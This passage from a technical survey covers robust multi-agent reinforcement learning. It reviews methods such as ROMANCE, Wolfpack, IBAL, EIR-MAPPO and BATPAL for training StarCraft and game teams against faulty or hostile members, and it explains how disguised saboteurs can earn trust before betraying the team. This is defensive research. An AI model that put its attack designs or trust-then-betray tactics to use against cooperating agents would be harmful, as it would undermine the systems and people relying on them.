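If the main danger is breakdown rather than sabotage, a team can train with members that fail at random. In the coach-assisted training of Zhao and colleagues, each member fails for a whole episode with probability $\alpha$. In their StarCraft experiments, a failed unit acts at random. After each episode, a "coach" compares the team's performance $e_t$ with a target $\beta$ and adjusts the failure rate:

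$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,\big(\mathbf{1}[e_t \ge \beta] - \alpha_t\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.003$, reaching the target raises the failure rate to 0.05285, and missing it lowers the rate to 0.04985. Because the increase is much larger than the decrease, the rate can keep rising even when the team misses the target most of the time. It levels off when the fraction of episodes that reach the target equals the failure rate.

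When each unit failed with probability 10%, this training raised the win rate over ordinary QMIX on all four maps, by 2.7 to 22.3 points. The largest gain, from 56.9% to 79.2% with three Stalkers against five Zealots, probably has little to do with failures, because the gain was already 21.6 points at a 1% failure rate, where about 97% of battles have no failed unit. The map with eight Marines against five Zealots gives better evidence that the training helps against failures. The coached and ordinary teams were level there at a 1% failure rate, but at 10% the coached team won 81.1% of its battles and the ordinary team won 71.6%.

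### Many attackers with few strikes

A team that trains against one attacker can overfit to it. To avoid this, *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, a method that trains the team against a changing population of attackers. Each attacker can alter at most $K$ actions per episode and learns only when to attack and which member to target. A fixed rule then makes that member take the action to which its own network assigns the lowest value.

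An attacker allowed only a few strikes tends to use them up at the start. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues penalise each attacker for departing from a reference policy that seldom strikes. They also reward the population of attackers for variety, measured by how much their choices of victim differ in the same situation. An archive keeps attackers that do a lot of damage or behave unusually, so the team still faces old attacks as new ones evolve.

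### Wolfpack: attacking those who respond

When an attacker targets one member at a time, the others can learn to cover for the victim. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also targets the members that would provide this cover. The attack first replaces one random member's action with the one that gives the lowest team value $Q_{tot}$, then does the same to $m$ other members over the next three steps.

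To choose these members, the attack calculates how much the first strike lowered the team value, $\Delta Q = Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s,\tilde{\mathbf{a}})$, where $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action after the strike. It then works out how one learning step meant to reduce that loss would change each other member's action values:

$$\tilde Q^j = Q^j - \eta\,\frac{\partial \Delta Q}{\partial Q^j},$$

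where $\eta$ is the step size. After converting the old and new values into action probabilities, it picks the $m$ members whose probabilities differ most. So the attack predicts who will respond from the team's networks, without waiting to see who actually does. The prediction seems useful, because striking the $m$ members nearest the victim instead did less damage and produced less robust teams.

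The attack also has to choose its moment. A transformer predicts the next states of the battle, and from these the attack estimates the total loss in team value, $\widehat{\Delta Q}_l$, if it begins at step $l$. It begins now, at step $t$, with probability

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\widehat{\Delta Q}_t/T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}\exp(\widehat{\Delta Q}_l/T)}.$$

Suppose an attack now would do 3 units of damage to the team and an attack at any of the other 19 steps would do 1. With $T=0.5$, the setting Lee and colleagues chose, the probability of attacking now is 74%. With $T=10$, it is 6%, close to the 5% expected by chance. A very low $T$ made the trained team less robust because the attacks kept happening at the same few steps.

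The matching defence, WALL, starts with a QMIX team that has had a million steps of ordinary training and trains it for three million more under Wolfpack attacks. The transformer keeps learning from the same battles. The table shows average win rates over six SMAC maps. The "evolved attackers" come from ROMANCE, and RARL trains a team against a single attacker that adapts to it.

| Training | No attack | Random strikes | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
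|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random strikes | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL did best in every column. Among the other teams, the one trained against random attacks did best against Wolfpack, so training against a more sophisticated attack doesn't always prepare a team better for an unfamiliar one.

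### IBAL: cutting a team in two

ROMANCE and Wolfpack both choose harmful actions by their low estimated value. Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), which three of Wolfpack's four authors presented in 2026 with a new colleague, instead reduces the influence that one part of the team has on the other. The influence of group $G_2$ on group $G_1$ is the mutual information between $G_2$'s actions and what $G_1$ does and then sees. It splits into two parts:

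$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2}) = I(o_{t+1}^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}) + I(a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2}),$$

all given the team's history. The first part is what $G_1$ can see of $G_2$'s actions, and the second is how closely the two groups' actions go together. IBAL attacks the first by hiding observations and the second by replacing actions. Its training loop runs as follows:

1. At the start of a battle, it draws a number from 0 to $K$ and puts that many randomly chosen members in $G_1$. The rest form $G_2$.
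2. At each step, it sets to zero the entries of each member's observation that depend most on the other group's actions.
3. The members choose their actions from what is left.
4. With probability $P_{act}$, it replaces $G_1$'s actions with those that share the least information with $G_2$'s.
5. The team learns from the resulting battles in the usual QMIX way.

To find the entries to hide, IBAL trains a network to predict a member's next observation from a teammate's action. If the prediction for an entry gets much worse when IBAL substitutes an action from another moment, that entry depends on the teammate. In StarCraft, these entries were the ones showing the other group's position and condition. IBAL scores each entry once and reuses the scores for every grouping, which saves a lot of computation.

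The replacement actions were mostly retreats. In the same situations, attacks that minimise value often made a unit move back and forth. Lee and colleagues attribute this to QMIX's unreliable estimates for actions the team rarely takes. IBAL doesn't use those estimates, so it also works with MAPPO. Under the interaction-breaking attack, a MAPPO team's win rate on 8m rose from 4.7% to 95.0% after IBAL training.

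### Fighting with a unit disabled

IBAL's clearest advantage is in battles where a random unit stands still throughout. The table gives the win rates with one unit disabled.

| Map | Ordinary QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2% | 55.4% | 37.5% | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 0% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 13.3% | 18.8% | 25.4% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8% | 86.5% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
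| MMM | 51.0% | 71.9% | 77.1% | 92.7% |

The IBAL team won 58.1% of its battles on MMM with two units disabled, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary team. In a replay on 8m, the weakened Marines fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then all fired at one enemy at a time.

The test has much in common with the training. On the three smallest maps, $K$ is 1 and the minimum value of $P_{act}$ is $1/K$, so in half of the training battles IBAL controls one random unit at every step. If that unit mostly retreats, the others get plenty of practice at fighting without it. Lee and colleagues also used this test on 2s3z and 8m to choose $K$ and the number of hidden entries, so the results on those two maps may slightly overstate the team's performance. Still, the team had to do well without having trained with a motionless unit.

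Hiding information during training worked better than corrupting it. On 8m, Lee and colleagues report a win rate of 88.4% for standard IBAL, which sets the selected entries to zero. Replacing the zeros with random noise lowered the win rate to 78.1%, and gradient-based noise lowered it to 38.5%. They suggest that noise leaves some information about the other group, so the members don't learn to do without it. The gap was smaller on MMM, where the win rate was 77.6% with gradient-based noise and 88.7% with standard IBAL. The paper describes these as results with one unit disabled, but its full tables list 87.0% on 8m and 92.7% on MMM for standard IBAL in that test. The 88.4% and 88.7% match its results under the interaction-breaking attack, so the comparison may have been made under that attack instead.

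### Do defences work against other attacks?

The same study compared how teams trained in nine ways performed under several attacks. The table shows five of these training methods on 8m. Gradient noise changes one random member's observation in the direction that lowers the value of its chosen action.

| Training | No attack | Gradient noise | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
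|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 92.8% | 75.7% | 70.8% | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Gradient noise | 98.0% | 96.5% | 86.4% | 41.7% | 10.4% |
| ROMANCE | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% |
| WALL | 96.5% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 88.4% |

In 2025, WALL did best against every attack in the comparison, which suggested that it was a general defence. A year later, it won between 0% and 26% of its battles on the six maps under the interaction-breaking attack. This fits what Li and colleagues found in their 82,620-experiment study, that robustness to one kind of disturbance is a poor guide to robustness to another.

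IBAL's results partly address this objection. It won between 70% and 99% of its battles against Wolfpack, which it had not trained with, though WALL did better on four of the six maps. In a food-gathering task with ten agents, IBAL's success rate under the interaction-breaking attack was 95%, compared with 56% for ordinary QMIX. The protection was weaker on SMACv2, where the units and starting positions vary. With five Terran units on each side, IBAL won 48.8% of its battles under that attack and QMIX won 10.9%.

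The test attacks came from different random seeds than the training attacks, but their designs were still known ones. Each used a fixed rule to choose the harmful change, such as taking the action with the lowest value or the least influence. Lin and colleagues' experiment with the Stalker showed that a learned hostile policy can do more damage than such rules. A convincing test would train a new attacker against the finished IBAL team without restricting which actions it can learn. Even that wouldn't establish the worst-case return, which requires a proof.

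### When the attacker is too strong

A team that loses every practice battle whatever it does has nothing to learn from, so all the recent methods limit the attacker. ROMANCE limits the number of strikes, Wolfpack limits the number of strikes and the number of members hit, and IBAL never puts more than half the team in $G_1$. IBAL also raises the upper limit on $P_{act}$ by 10% at a time, and only while the team's success rate is at least 80%.

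These limits work, but they need tuning for each task. On 8m, WALL was most robust with three follow-up victims, and learning deteriorated with four. On MMM, which has ten units, four victims worked best. For IBAL, the best $K$ was 1 on 2s3z, while on 8m the results held for $K$ up to 4. Hiding too many entries or replacing actions too often also made the teams less robust.

The strongest attack isn't necessarily the best one to train with. When the Wolfpack attack started with the member whose loss would hurt most, instead of a random one, it did slightly more damage on MMM, but teams trained against it were generally less robust. Lee and colleagues attribute the random version's advantage in training to its greater variety of targets.

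### What caution costs

Earlier methods lost some performance when every team member was honest. RARL's average win rate was 92.5% and ROMANCE's was 97.0%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary QMIX. WALL and IBAL show no such loss on average. Without an attack, IBAL's win rate was at least as high as QMIX's on all six SMAC maps, but QMIX already wins nearly every battle on most of them, which leaves little room for a difference. SMACv2 is a better test, and IBAL had a higher win rate than QMIX in all three scenarios there, for instance 78.1% against 60.9% with Terran units.

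Training time went up in all cases. Averaged over four maps, ordinary QMIX took about 47 hours, IBAL 56, and WALL and ROMANCE about 100 each.

Caution can make a member do worse with honest partners, even though the SMAC results show little sign of this. In the game with actions A and B, a member that can't tell a good partner from a bad one would learn B if an attacker appeared in half of its training episodes, and would then earn 6 instead of 8 with every honest partner. StarCraft teams apparently have safe tactics that are about as good as the fragile ones. Where no such tactics exist, a member can avoid the loss only by working out which kind of partner it has, which belief-based methods such as EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL are designed to help it do.

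## How should a member act when it does not know whom to trust?

A member can estimate the probability that each teammate is hostile, update it as evidence comes in, and choose the best action given those estimates. Teams trained to do this usually did better under attack than other robust teams, and the best of them lost no performance when everyone was honest. The approach is weaker against an adversary that behaves well until the others trust it. Neither of the two main methods, EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL, accounts for members that change sides during an episode.

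### Hidden types and beliefs

Li and colleagues model a team that may have a Byzantine member as a Bayesian game, in which players lack information about each other. At the start of an episode, each member $i$ randomly receives a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if the member is honest and 1 if an adversary controls its actions. The adversary knows everyone's type, but honest members don't know their teammates' types. Types stay fixed for the episode, and at most one member is hostile. A team of four therefore has five possible combinations of types, because either nobody is hostile or one of the four is.

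An honest member's belief assigns each possibility a probability based on the member's past observations. After each new observation, the member updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that uses such beliefs to play the board game Avalon. Three of the five players are loyal and two are spies. Small groups go on missions, and a spy in the group can secretly make the mission fail. DeepRole assigns a probability to each of the 60 ways the roles could be distributed. Separate probabilities for each player would lose information, because when two players go on a mission that fails, either could be loyal but not both.

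When DeepRole joined four human players, its side won 60% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% for a human in the same seat. In games where three missions succeeded, it quickly identified the spies. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified them.

### One odd signal

In the earlier two-action game, the team's convention A is worth playing only while the probability of a hostile partner is below 10%. Suppose the honest member initially believes there is a 5% chance that its partner is hostile. It can't see its partner's action, but after each round it gets a signal that looks either normal or odd. The signal is odd 10% of the time with an honest partner and 60% of the time with a hostile partner.

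After one odd signal, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.24 .$$

The table continues the example with two normal signals. Its last three columns show the expected reward for each action in the next round and the better choice.

| Latest signal | Belief that the partner is hostile | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 7.0 | 6 | A |
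| Odd | 24% | 3.2 | 6 | B |
| Normal | 12% | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| Normal | 6% | 6.8 | 6 | A |

The member drops the convention after a single odd signal because being wrong about A is so harmful, even though the partner is probably still honest. The member returns to the convention two rounds later.

### Best on average, or best given the evidence

Li and colleagues use two terms from game theory for this difference. An *ex ante* robust policy is the best one on average over the prior $p(\theta)$, the probabilities that held before the episode began. An *ex interim* robust policy is the best one on average over the current belief $p(\theta \mid H)$, where $H$ is the history so far:

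$$\pi_{\text{ante}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

$$\pi_{\text{interim}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the members have types $\theta$, and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy. In both definitions a hostile member minimizes this return, and the definitions differ only in the weights they give to the possible types. In the example, an *ex ante* member would use 5% in every round and never leave the convention.

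Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against a worst-case adversary. As evidence accumulates, the belief converges to the true type, and the *ex interim* policy is then the best one for that type. The theorem requires a finite number of types, each with a prior probability above zero.

It also assumes that hostile members eventually behave differently from honest ones, since otherwise no amount of evidence would distinguish them. It applies only in the limit of infinite time, but a StarCraft battle may end before the belief settles.

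The contrast is partly a matter of definition. A perfect planner could decide before the episode how to react to every possible signal, and the plan with the best average return over the prior would already include sensible reactions. Li and colleagues' *ex ante* definition rules this out because it applies the prior weights after every history, so their comparison is in effect between using evidence about teammates and ignoring it.

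### Why a good policy may be random

When all members are honest, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. This is not guaranteed when a member is hostile, because that member can exploit predictable behaviour.

In one of Li and colleagues' test games, two agents each choose between two actions for 100 rounds. In one state they succeed if their actions match, and in the other if their actions differ. If the honest agent always picks the same action in a given state, a hostile partner can make every round fail. If it picks at random with equal probability, half the rounds succeed whatever the partner does. But random play succeeds only half the time even with an honest partner, while a fixed convention would succeed every time. The agent therefore has to work out whether its partner is honest before it can choose well.

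*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a larger version, in which $n$ players each choose 0 or 1 and the team wins only if all the choices match. One randomly chosen player is hostile. Without communication, the honest players can do no better than choose at random, which wins with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, or 1 in 16 for five players. With private messages, they can guess who the hostile player is and agree on a number without that player, which raises the probability to $1/(n+1)$, or 1 in 6.

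### How EIR-MAPPO learns

Li and colleagues' method, EIR-MAPPO (*ex interim* robust MAPPO), learns such a policy. A member would need to know its teammates' and the adversary's policies to apply Bayes' rule exactly, and it doesn't know them during play. Instead, a network with memory estimates the belief from the member's own observations. The true types are known during training, so the network can learn from its errors. The member's policy takes the belief as an extra input.

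The critic learns from a modified value update:

$$Q(s,\bar{\mathbf a},b) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\hat\pi}\; R(s,\bar{\mathbf a}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b'}\big[Q(s',\bar{\mathbf a}',b')\big].$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf a}$ is the joint action that takes effect, including the hostile member's part. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, its value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. But the future value is an average over the possible types, weighted by the updated belief $b'$, with the adversary choosing the worst action for each type.

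The adversary and the team learn together, but the adversary learns faster, so it stays close to the most damaging response to the current team. Because the team changes slowly, it learns against a nearly stable opponent. Li and colleagues prove that this converges to the *ex interim* solution under certain assumptions, including that a stable solution exists. In practice, a much higher learning rate made the adversary unstable, so they gave both sides the same rate and updated the adversary every training round but the team only once every five or ten rounds.

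Half of the training episodes have no adversary, and in the other half each member is equally likely to be the hostile one. A belief network trained on this mixture will overestimate the probability of an attack where attacks are rare. Suppose it gives a 50% probability that some member is hostile. If attacks occur in one episode out of 1,000, the same evidence justifies a probability of only about 0.1%. An operator who knows the true rate could correct for this, but the rate is often unknown.

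### Four Marines against three

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the matching game, in a food-gathering task with four agents, and on a StarCraft map called 4m vs 3m. Four Marines face three on this map, so if one of the four turns hostile, the other three still have an even fight. Teams of three usually win such fights, and SMAC doesn't let a unit shoot its allies. So if the team loses, either the hostile Marine misled or obstructed the others, or they never learned to fight well.

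After training, Li and colleagues froze the team's policy and belief network, then trained a new adversary against each member in turn. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments: 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in food gathering and 20 in StarCraft. It did as well as a version that received the true types, so not knowing who was hostile barely reduced its reward. When everyone was honest, it performed about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

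Replays of the StarCraft battles show what the other teams did wrong. A hostile Marine walked away from one team and drew two teammates away with it, leaving the last Marine to face three enemies. In a team trained the same way as EIR-MAPPO but without beliefs, two damaged Marines retreated when the hostile one stepped forward, apparently expecting it to shield them. The enemy then killed a third, badly damaged Marine. The EIR-MAPPO team concentrated its fire and sent its healthiest Marine to the front while the weaker ones fell back.

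Further tests used random actions, altered observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO achieved a higher reward than the rival methods, by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in food gathering and 25.45% in StarCraft. It was robust to altered observations even though it had not trained on them. Li and colleagues attribute this to a misled member doing harm only through its actions, which the team had learned to handle.

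EIR-MAPPO's advantage over the team without beliefs might come partly from having a memory at all. The policy networks had no memory in either team, so only the belief network could carry information from one step to the next. Li and colleagues also made the food-gathering test easier by switching off collisions, which meant the hostile agent couldn't block the other agents.

### Bad members that are not doing their worst

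EIR-MAPPO's belief distinguishes only between honest members and worst-case adversaries. A member with a sticky motor, or an intruder with some goal unrelated to the team's reward, is neither. Kazari and Dán give three reasons why planning for the worst case can serve a team badly against such members:

- The best response to a mild fault may be very different from the best response to sabotage. Cutting a slightly faulty member out of the plan wastes the help it can still give.
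- Training may never find the worst case, because an adversary that learns by small improvements can get stuck on a mediocre attack.
- A team that has seen variations of only one attack may fail to recognise another. It then doesn't use the defence it learned, and can end up with less than the return that max–min training was meant to secure.

Their method, BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning), trains the team against adversaries of several grades. The grading uses an ordinary cooperative team as a reference. Let $V_{\max}$ be that team's return when everyone is honest, $V_{\min}$ its return when a given member does its worst, and $V$ its return when that member follows some other policy. The severity of that policy is

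$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}} .$$

Severity runs from 0 for harmless behaviour to 1 for the worst attack. BATPAL divides this range into $K$ equal classes, usually four. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán used 15.3 for $V_{\max}$ and 4 for $V_{\min}$, so an attack that leaves the reference team with a value of 10 has a severity of 0.47 and belongs to class 2. The team's belief covers both who is hostile and the attack's class, which makes 21 possibilities for a team of five.

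For each class, BATPAL trains an adversary to do as much harm as possible to the current team while keeping its harm to the reference team within the limits of the class. If $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest returns the class allows, the adversary minimises

$$V_{\text{current}} - \lambda \log (V_{\text{ref}} - l) - \lambda \log (h - V_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty grows without limit as the reference return approaches either boundary. Without it, the four adversaries might all turn into the same attack. Keeping their severities different should also make their behavior differ.

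### What the regret bound promises

*Regret* is how much less a policy earns against an attack than the best possible policy would. Kazari and Dán prove that, if a team uses the max–min policy for class $k$ and faces an attack from that class, its regret is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K} .$$

On 2s3z with four classes, the bound is 2.8 for the mildest class and 11.3 for the most severe. With a single class, it would be 11.3 for every attack. Finer classes therefore tighten the bound for mild attacks but not for the worst ones.

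The bound limits how badly planning by class can go wrong, but it doesn't prove that BATPAL improves on having no defence. The ordinary reference team also satisfies the bound, because by definition that team loses at most $k/K$ of the range to a class $k$ attack, and no team can get more than $V_{\max}$. The bound also applies only to a team that already knows the member and the class, so it doesn't cover losses while the team is working them out. Evidence of an improvement has to come from experiments.

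### How BATPAL performed

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with EIR-MAPPO and two other robust methods. Gen-Maxmin trains against an adversary that sabotages each step with probability one half, and RAP trains against several worst-case adversaries. The table shows win rates on 2s3z. The last column is for teams that knew the attack and had trained against it, which roughly indicates the best achievable result. The final three attacks were new to all the robust teams, and two of them came from adversaries trained both to do damage and to look normal.

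| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Ordinary MAPPO | Attack known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| BATPAL's class 1 (mildest) | 66% | 49% | 84% | 79% | 58% | 96% |
| BATPAL's class 4 (most severe) | 70% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| EIR-MAPPO's adversary | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
| New, undisguised | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
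| New, disguised | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| New, more disguised | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

BATPAL did much better than the others against severe attacks, and outperformed EIR-MAPPO even against EIR-MAPPO's own adversary. EIR-MAPPO's poor results are consistent with its success on 4m vs 3m, because 2s3z is harder. One hostile unit there leaves four honest units against five enemies, so the honest units have to fight unusually well as well as avoid being misled.

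Against the mildest class, however, BATPAL did worse than both Gen-Maxmin and RAP on this map. This result counts against the argument that worst-case planning fails mainly against mild faults. BATPAL had the best result among the robust methods against each environment's mildest class in only three of the study's six environments.

The food-gathering task supports the argument better. When everyone was honest, BATPAL scored 1.00, ordinary MAPPO 0.97 and EIR-MAPPO 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the worst result in the comparison and 1 is the best. EIR-MAPPO had shown no such loss in Li and colleagues' smaller version of the task. BATPAL scored well even though at least four fifths of its training episodes include an attack, so a suspicious prior doesn't by itself make a team too cautious. Its members apparently recognise an honest team quickly.

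Without the belief, BATPAL's win rate on 2s3z against the new undisguised attack fell from 72% to 33%. A team given the true type instead of a belief won only 34%. Kazari and Dán's explanation is that the type indicates how severe an attack is but not what it does. A graded belief may also let the team combine responses it learned for several classes, whereas an exact label commits it to one.

Training against varied adversaries wasn't enough either. A team trained against four fixed adversaries, each balancing damage against disguise differently, won 42% of games under the same attack. BATPAL's win rate also depended on the number of classes. It won only 16% with three classes instead of four, and 79% with five. On the larger map MMM, the number of classes made almost no difference.

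Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as training an ordinary MAPPO team, and slightly longer than the other robust methods took. Training time would rise faster with more hostile members, because the belief has to cover every group that might be hostile, and a team of ten has 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained one MMM team for attacks on three members. Against the undisguised attack, it won 32% of its battles with two hostile members and none with three.

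### Earning trust first

*Deception in Social Learning* raised the possibility, in 2021, that a hostile agent could cooperate at first to do more damage later. The paper doesn't measure this danger, but the two-action game can. Suppose a hostile partner plays A and produces normal signals for ten rounds, then switches to playing B and producing odd signals. By the tenth round, the honest member's belief that its partner is hostile has fallen from 5% to about 0.002%. It then takes five odd signals to raise that belief above 10%, and the member loses 12 in each of those rounds. Over the 15 rounds, it earns 20. If the partner had sabotaged every round from the start, the member would have switched to B after the first round and earned 72.

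The honest member wrongly assumes that a hostile partner produces odd signals 60% of the time from the beginning. If it expected hostile partners to behave well for ten rounds, its belief that the partner is hostile would stay at 5% after ten normal signals. The accuracy of a member's belief therefore depends on how accurately it models the adversary.

Even a correct model doesn't help if the adversary can stay hidden until the decisive moment. Carminati and colleagues give an example with three players, one of them hostile. After some discussion, the players elect a winner, and the team succeeds if that player is honest. The hostile player behaves like the others, so the honest players learn nothing about who is hostile and can win at most two thirds of the time.

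With a small shared secret, however, the honest players can win every time. Suppose the two honest players' cards carry different marks, say a circle and a square, and everyone announces a mark. If the hostile player says "circle", the player who said "square" is the only one with that mark and must be honest. If the hostile player says "square", the player who said "circle" must be honest. In a real team, though, an intruder who took over a member would probably get that member's secrets as well.

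Carminati and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the team's strategy. Otherwise the honest players could agree on a password and identify everyone at once. Under this assumption, they prove that hiding who is hostile can reduce what a team can achieve by a factor of up to $n$ when one of $n$ players is hostile. With two hostile players among ten, the factor can be 45.

In many tasks, an adversary has to help the team to earn its trust. A Marine that fights properly for most of a battle has already helped to win it. This strategy is more dangerous to the team when one late betrayal can undo everything, as in the election. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) introduced a game, Rescue the General, to study the choice between pursuing a hidden goal and concealing it, and trained some agents with an extra reward for deception.

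The two disguised attacks on BATPAL are the closest test of a well-behaved saboteur on a cooperative team. On 2s3z, a team that knew the attack won 83% of the time against the less disguised one, compared with 75% against the undisguised attack, while BATPAL's win rate was 52% compared with 72%. In the other three environments where Kazari and Dán made the comparison, the gap between BATPAL and the informed team was also wider for this disguised attack than for the undisguised one. Disguise may have delayed BATPAL's recognition of the attack, but some of the gap exists because the informed team had also trained against the exact attack.

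Li and colleagues' adversaries could in principle have learned to earn trust, since they trained against the team's frozen belief network. But the adversaries' policy networks had no memory, which would have made a long deception hard.

### Members that change sides

A member hijacked halfway through an episode has a record of honest behavior from before the hijacking. Both methods assume that types stay fixed, so old evidence never loses weight. In the two-action game, after 100 normal signals, the honest member would need to see 46 odd ones in a row before giving up the convention.

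The remedy is for the member to assume a small chance, each round, that an honest partner turns hostile. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability it assigns to the partner being hostile can't fall much below 0.1%, however long the partner's good record. Three odd signals in a row then raise that probability to 30%. The CUSUM detector limits the weight of a good record in a similar way.

Allowing for change also makes false alarms more common. If honest partners produce odd signals independently, any three consecutive signals are all odd with probability 1 in 1,000. A member that assumes its partner's type is fixed, and has seen a long good record, would ignore them, while one that allows for change would abandon an honest partner for a few rounds. The loss is small in this game, because each unnecessary round of B lowers the payoff by 2, while each round of misplaced trust lowers it by 18.

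Li and colleagues say their model extends straightforwardly to adversaries that act only some of the time. The mathematics is simple, but the belief network would need training episodes in which members change sides, and neither study included any.

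## What can be guaranteed against a hidden saboteur?

If a team has an exact model of its task and knows which members an intruder controls, it can calculate the highest return it can guarantee against any sabotage. A team that has to learn from experience can keep its actual losses small in the long run, but it may not learn how it would fare against a worse attack. These guarantees cover harmful actions, not false messages. The most direct ones come from Sun and Wang's August 2026 paper, whose model is much simpler than a team of neural networks.

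### A plan that some members ignore

In Sun and Wang's model, a central planner sees the state and announces a joint action, which assigns an action to each member. A compromised group of members may take any other actions instead. The planner doesn't know who is in this group, which stays the same for all $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. After the members act, the planner sees the reward and the next state, but not the actions they took.

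Certificates for messages don't help here, and neither do detectors like those of Kazari and colleagues, which need to observe each member's actions.

How much a team can guarantee depends heavily on what the saboteur knows when it acts. Suppose the team picks site X or site Y, and the saboteur can spoil one of them. The team earns 1 if its site is intact and 0 otherwise. A saboteur that sees the plan always spoils the chosen site, so the team gets 0. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the saboteur sees how it landed. But if the saboteur has to choose without seeing the plan, a coin toss guarantees the team an average of one half, even if the saboteur knows that the team is tossing a coin. Any bias would lower that guarantee. If the team picked X 70% of the time, the saboteur could spoil X and the team would average 0.3.

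Secrecy is therefore worth half the reward in this game. In practice, a planner might gain some of this advantage by telling each member only its own part of the plan, but that wouldn't stop a saboteur that can wait and watch where its teammates go.

### Planning for the worst, one step at a time

With a known model and a known compromised group, the planner can work backwards from the last step. Let $V_h(s)$ be the return it can guarantee from state $s$ at step $h$, and let $u$ be the actions that the saboteurs substitute. If they see the plan $a$ first, then

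$$V_h(s) = \max_a \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[R_h + V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a,u\big].$$

If they act blind, the planner chooses a probability $p(a)$ for each plan, and the saboteurs respond to the probabilities instead of the plan itself:

$$V_h(s) = \max_p \min_u \sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_h + V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a,u\big].$$

Sun and Wang prove that these recursions give the best worst-case return, $v^*$. When the saboteurs can see the plan, the planner can achieve $v^*$ with a policy that uses no randomness and no memory of earlier steps. The saboteurs gain nothing from randomness or memory either, so they can't benefit from earning trust first, because this policy never relies on trust.

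Both cases belong to an older theory of *robust decision processes*, in which an adversary chooses the probabilities of what happens next from a permitted set. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that a deterministic policy is enough if the adversary can choose separately for every state and action. If it must make one choice per state that covers all actions, every optimal policy may be random. If choices in different states can constrain each other in arbitrary ways, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory. Sun and Wang avoid this difficulty by setting no limit on the number of strikes in an episode. With a limit, a strike now would leave fewer for later, so the steps would no longer be independent.

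### Security regret

The planner usually doesn't know who is compromised or exactly how actions affect the world, so it has to learn over many episodes. Sun and Wang measure its success by *security regret*, which in each episode is the difference between $v^*$ and the worst-case return $W(\pi_k)$ of the planner's policy $\pi_k$. The benchmark $v^*$ is demanding because it is the return a planner could guarantee if it knew the compromised group and the model.

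Let $m_k$ be the expected return against the attack that actually took place in episode $k$. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(v^*-m_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^K \big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big).$$

The first sum on the right is ordinary *return regret*, the reward the team missed. The second, $D_K$, is the *response gap*, which is never negative and measures how much worse the attacks could have been.

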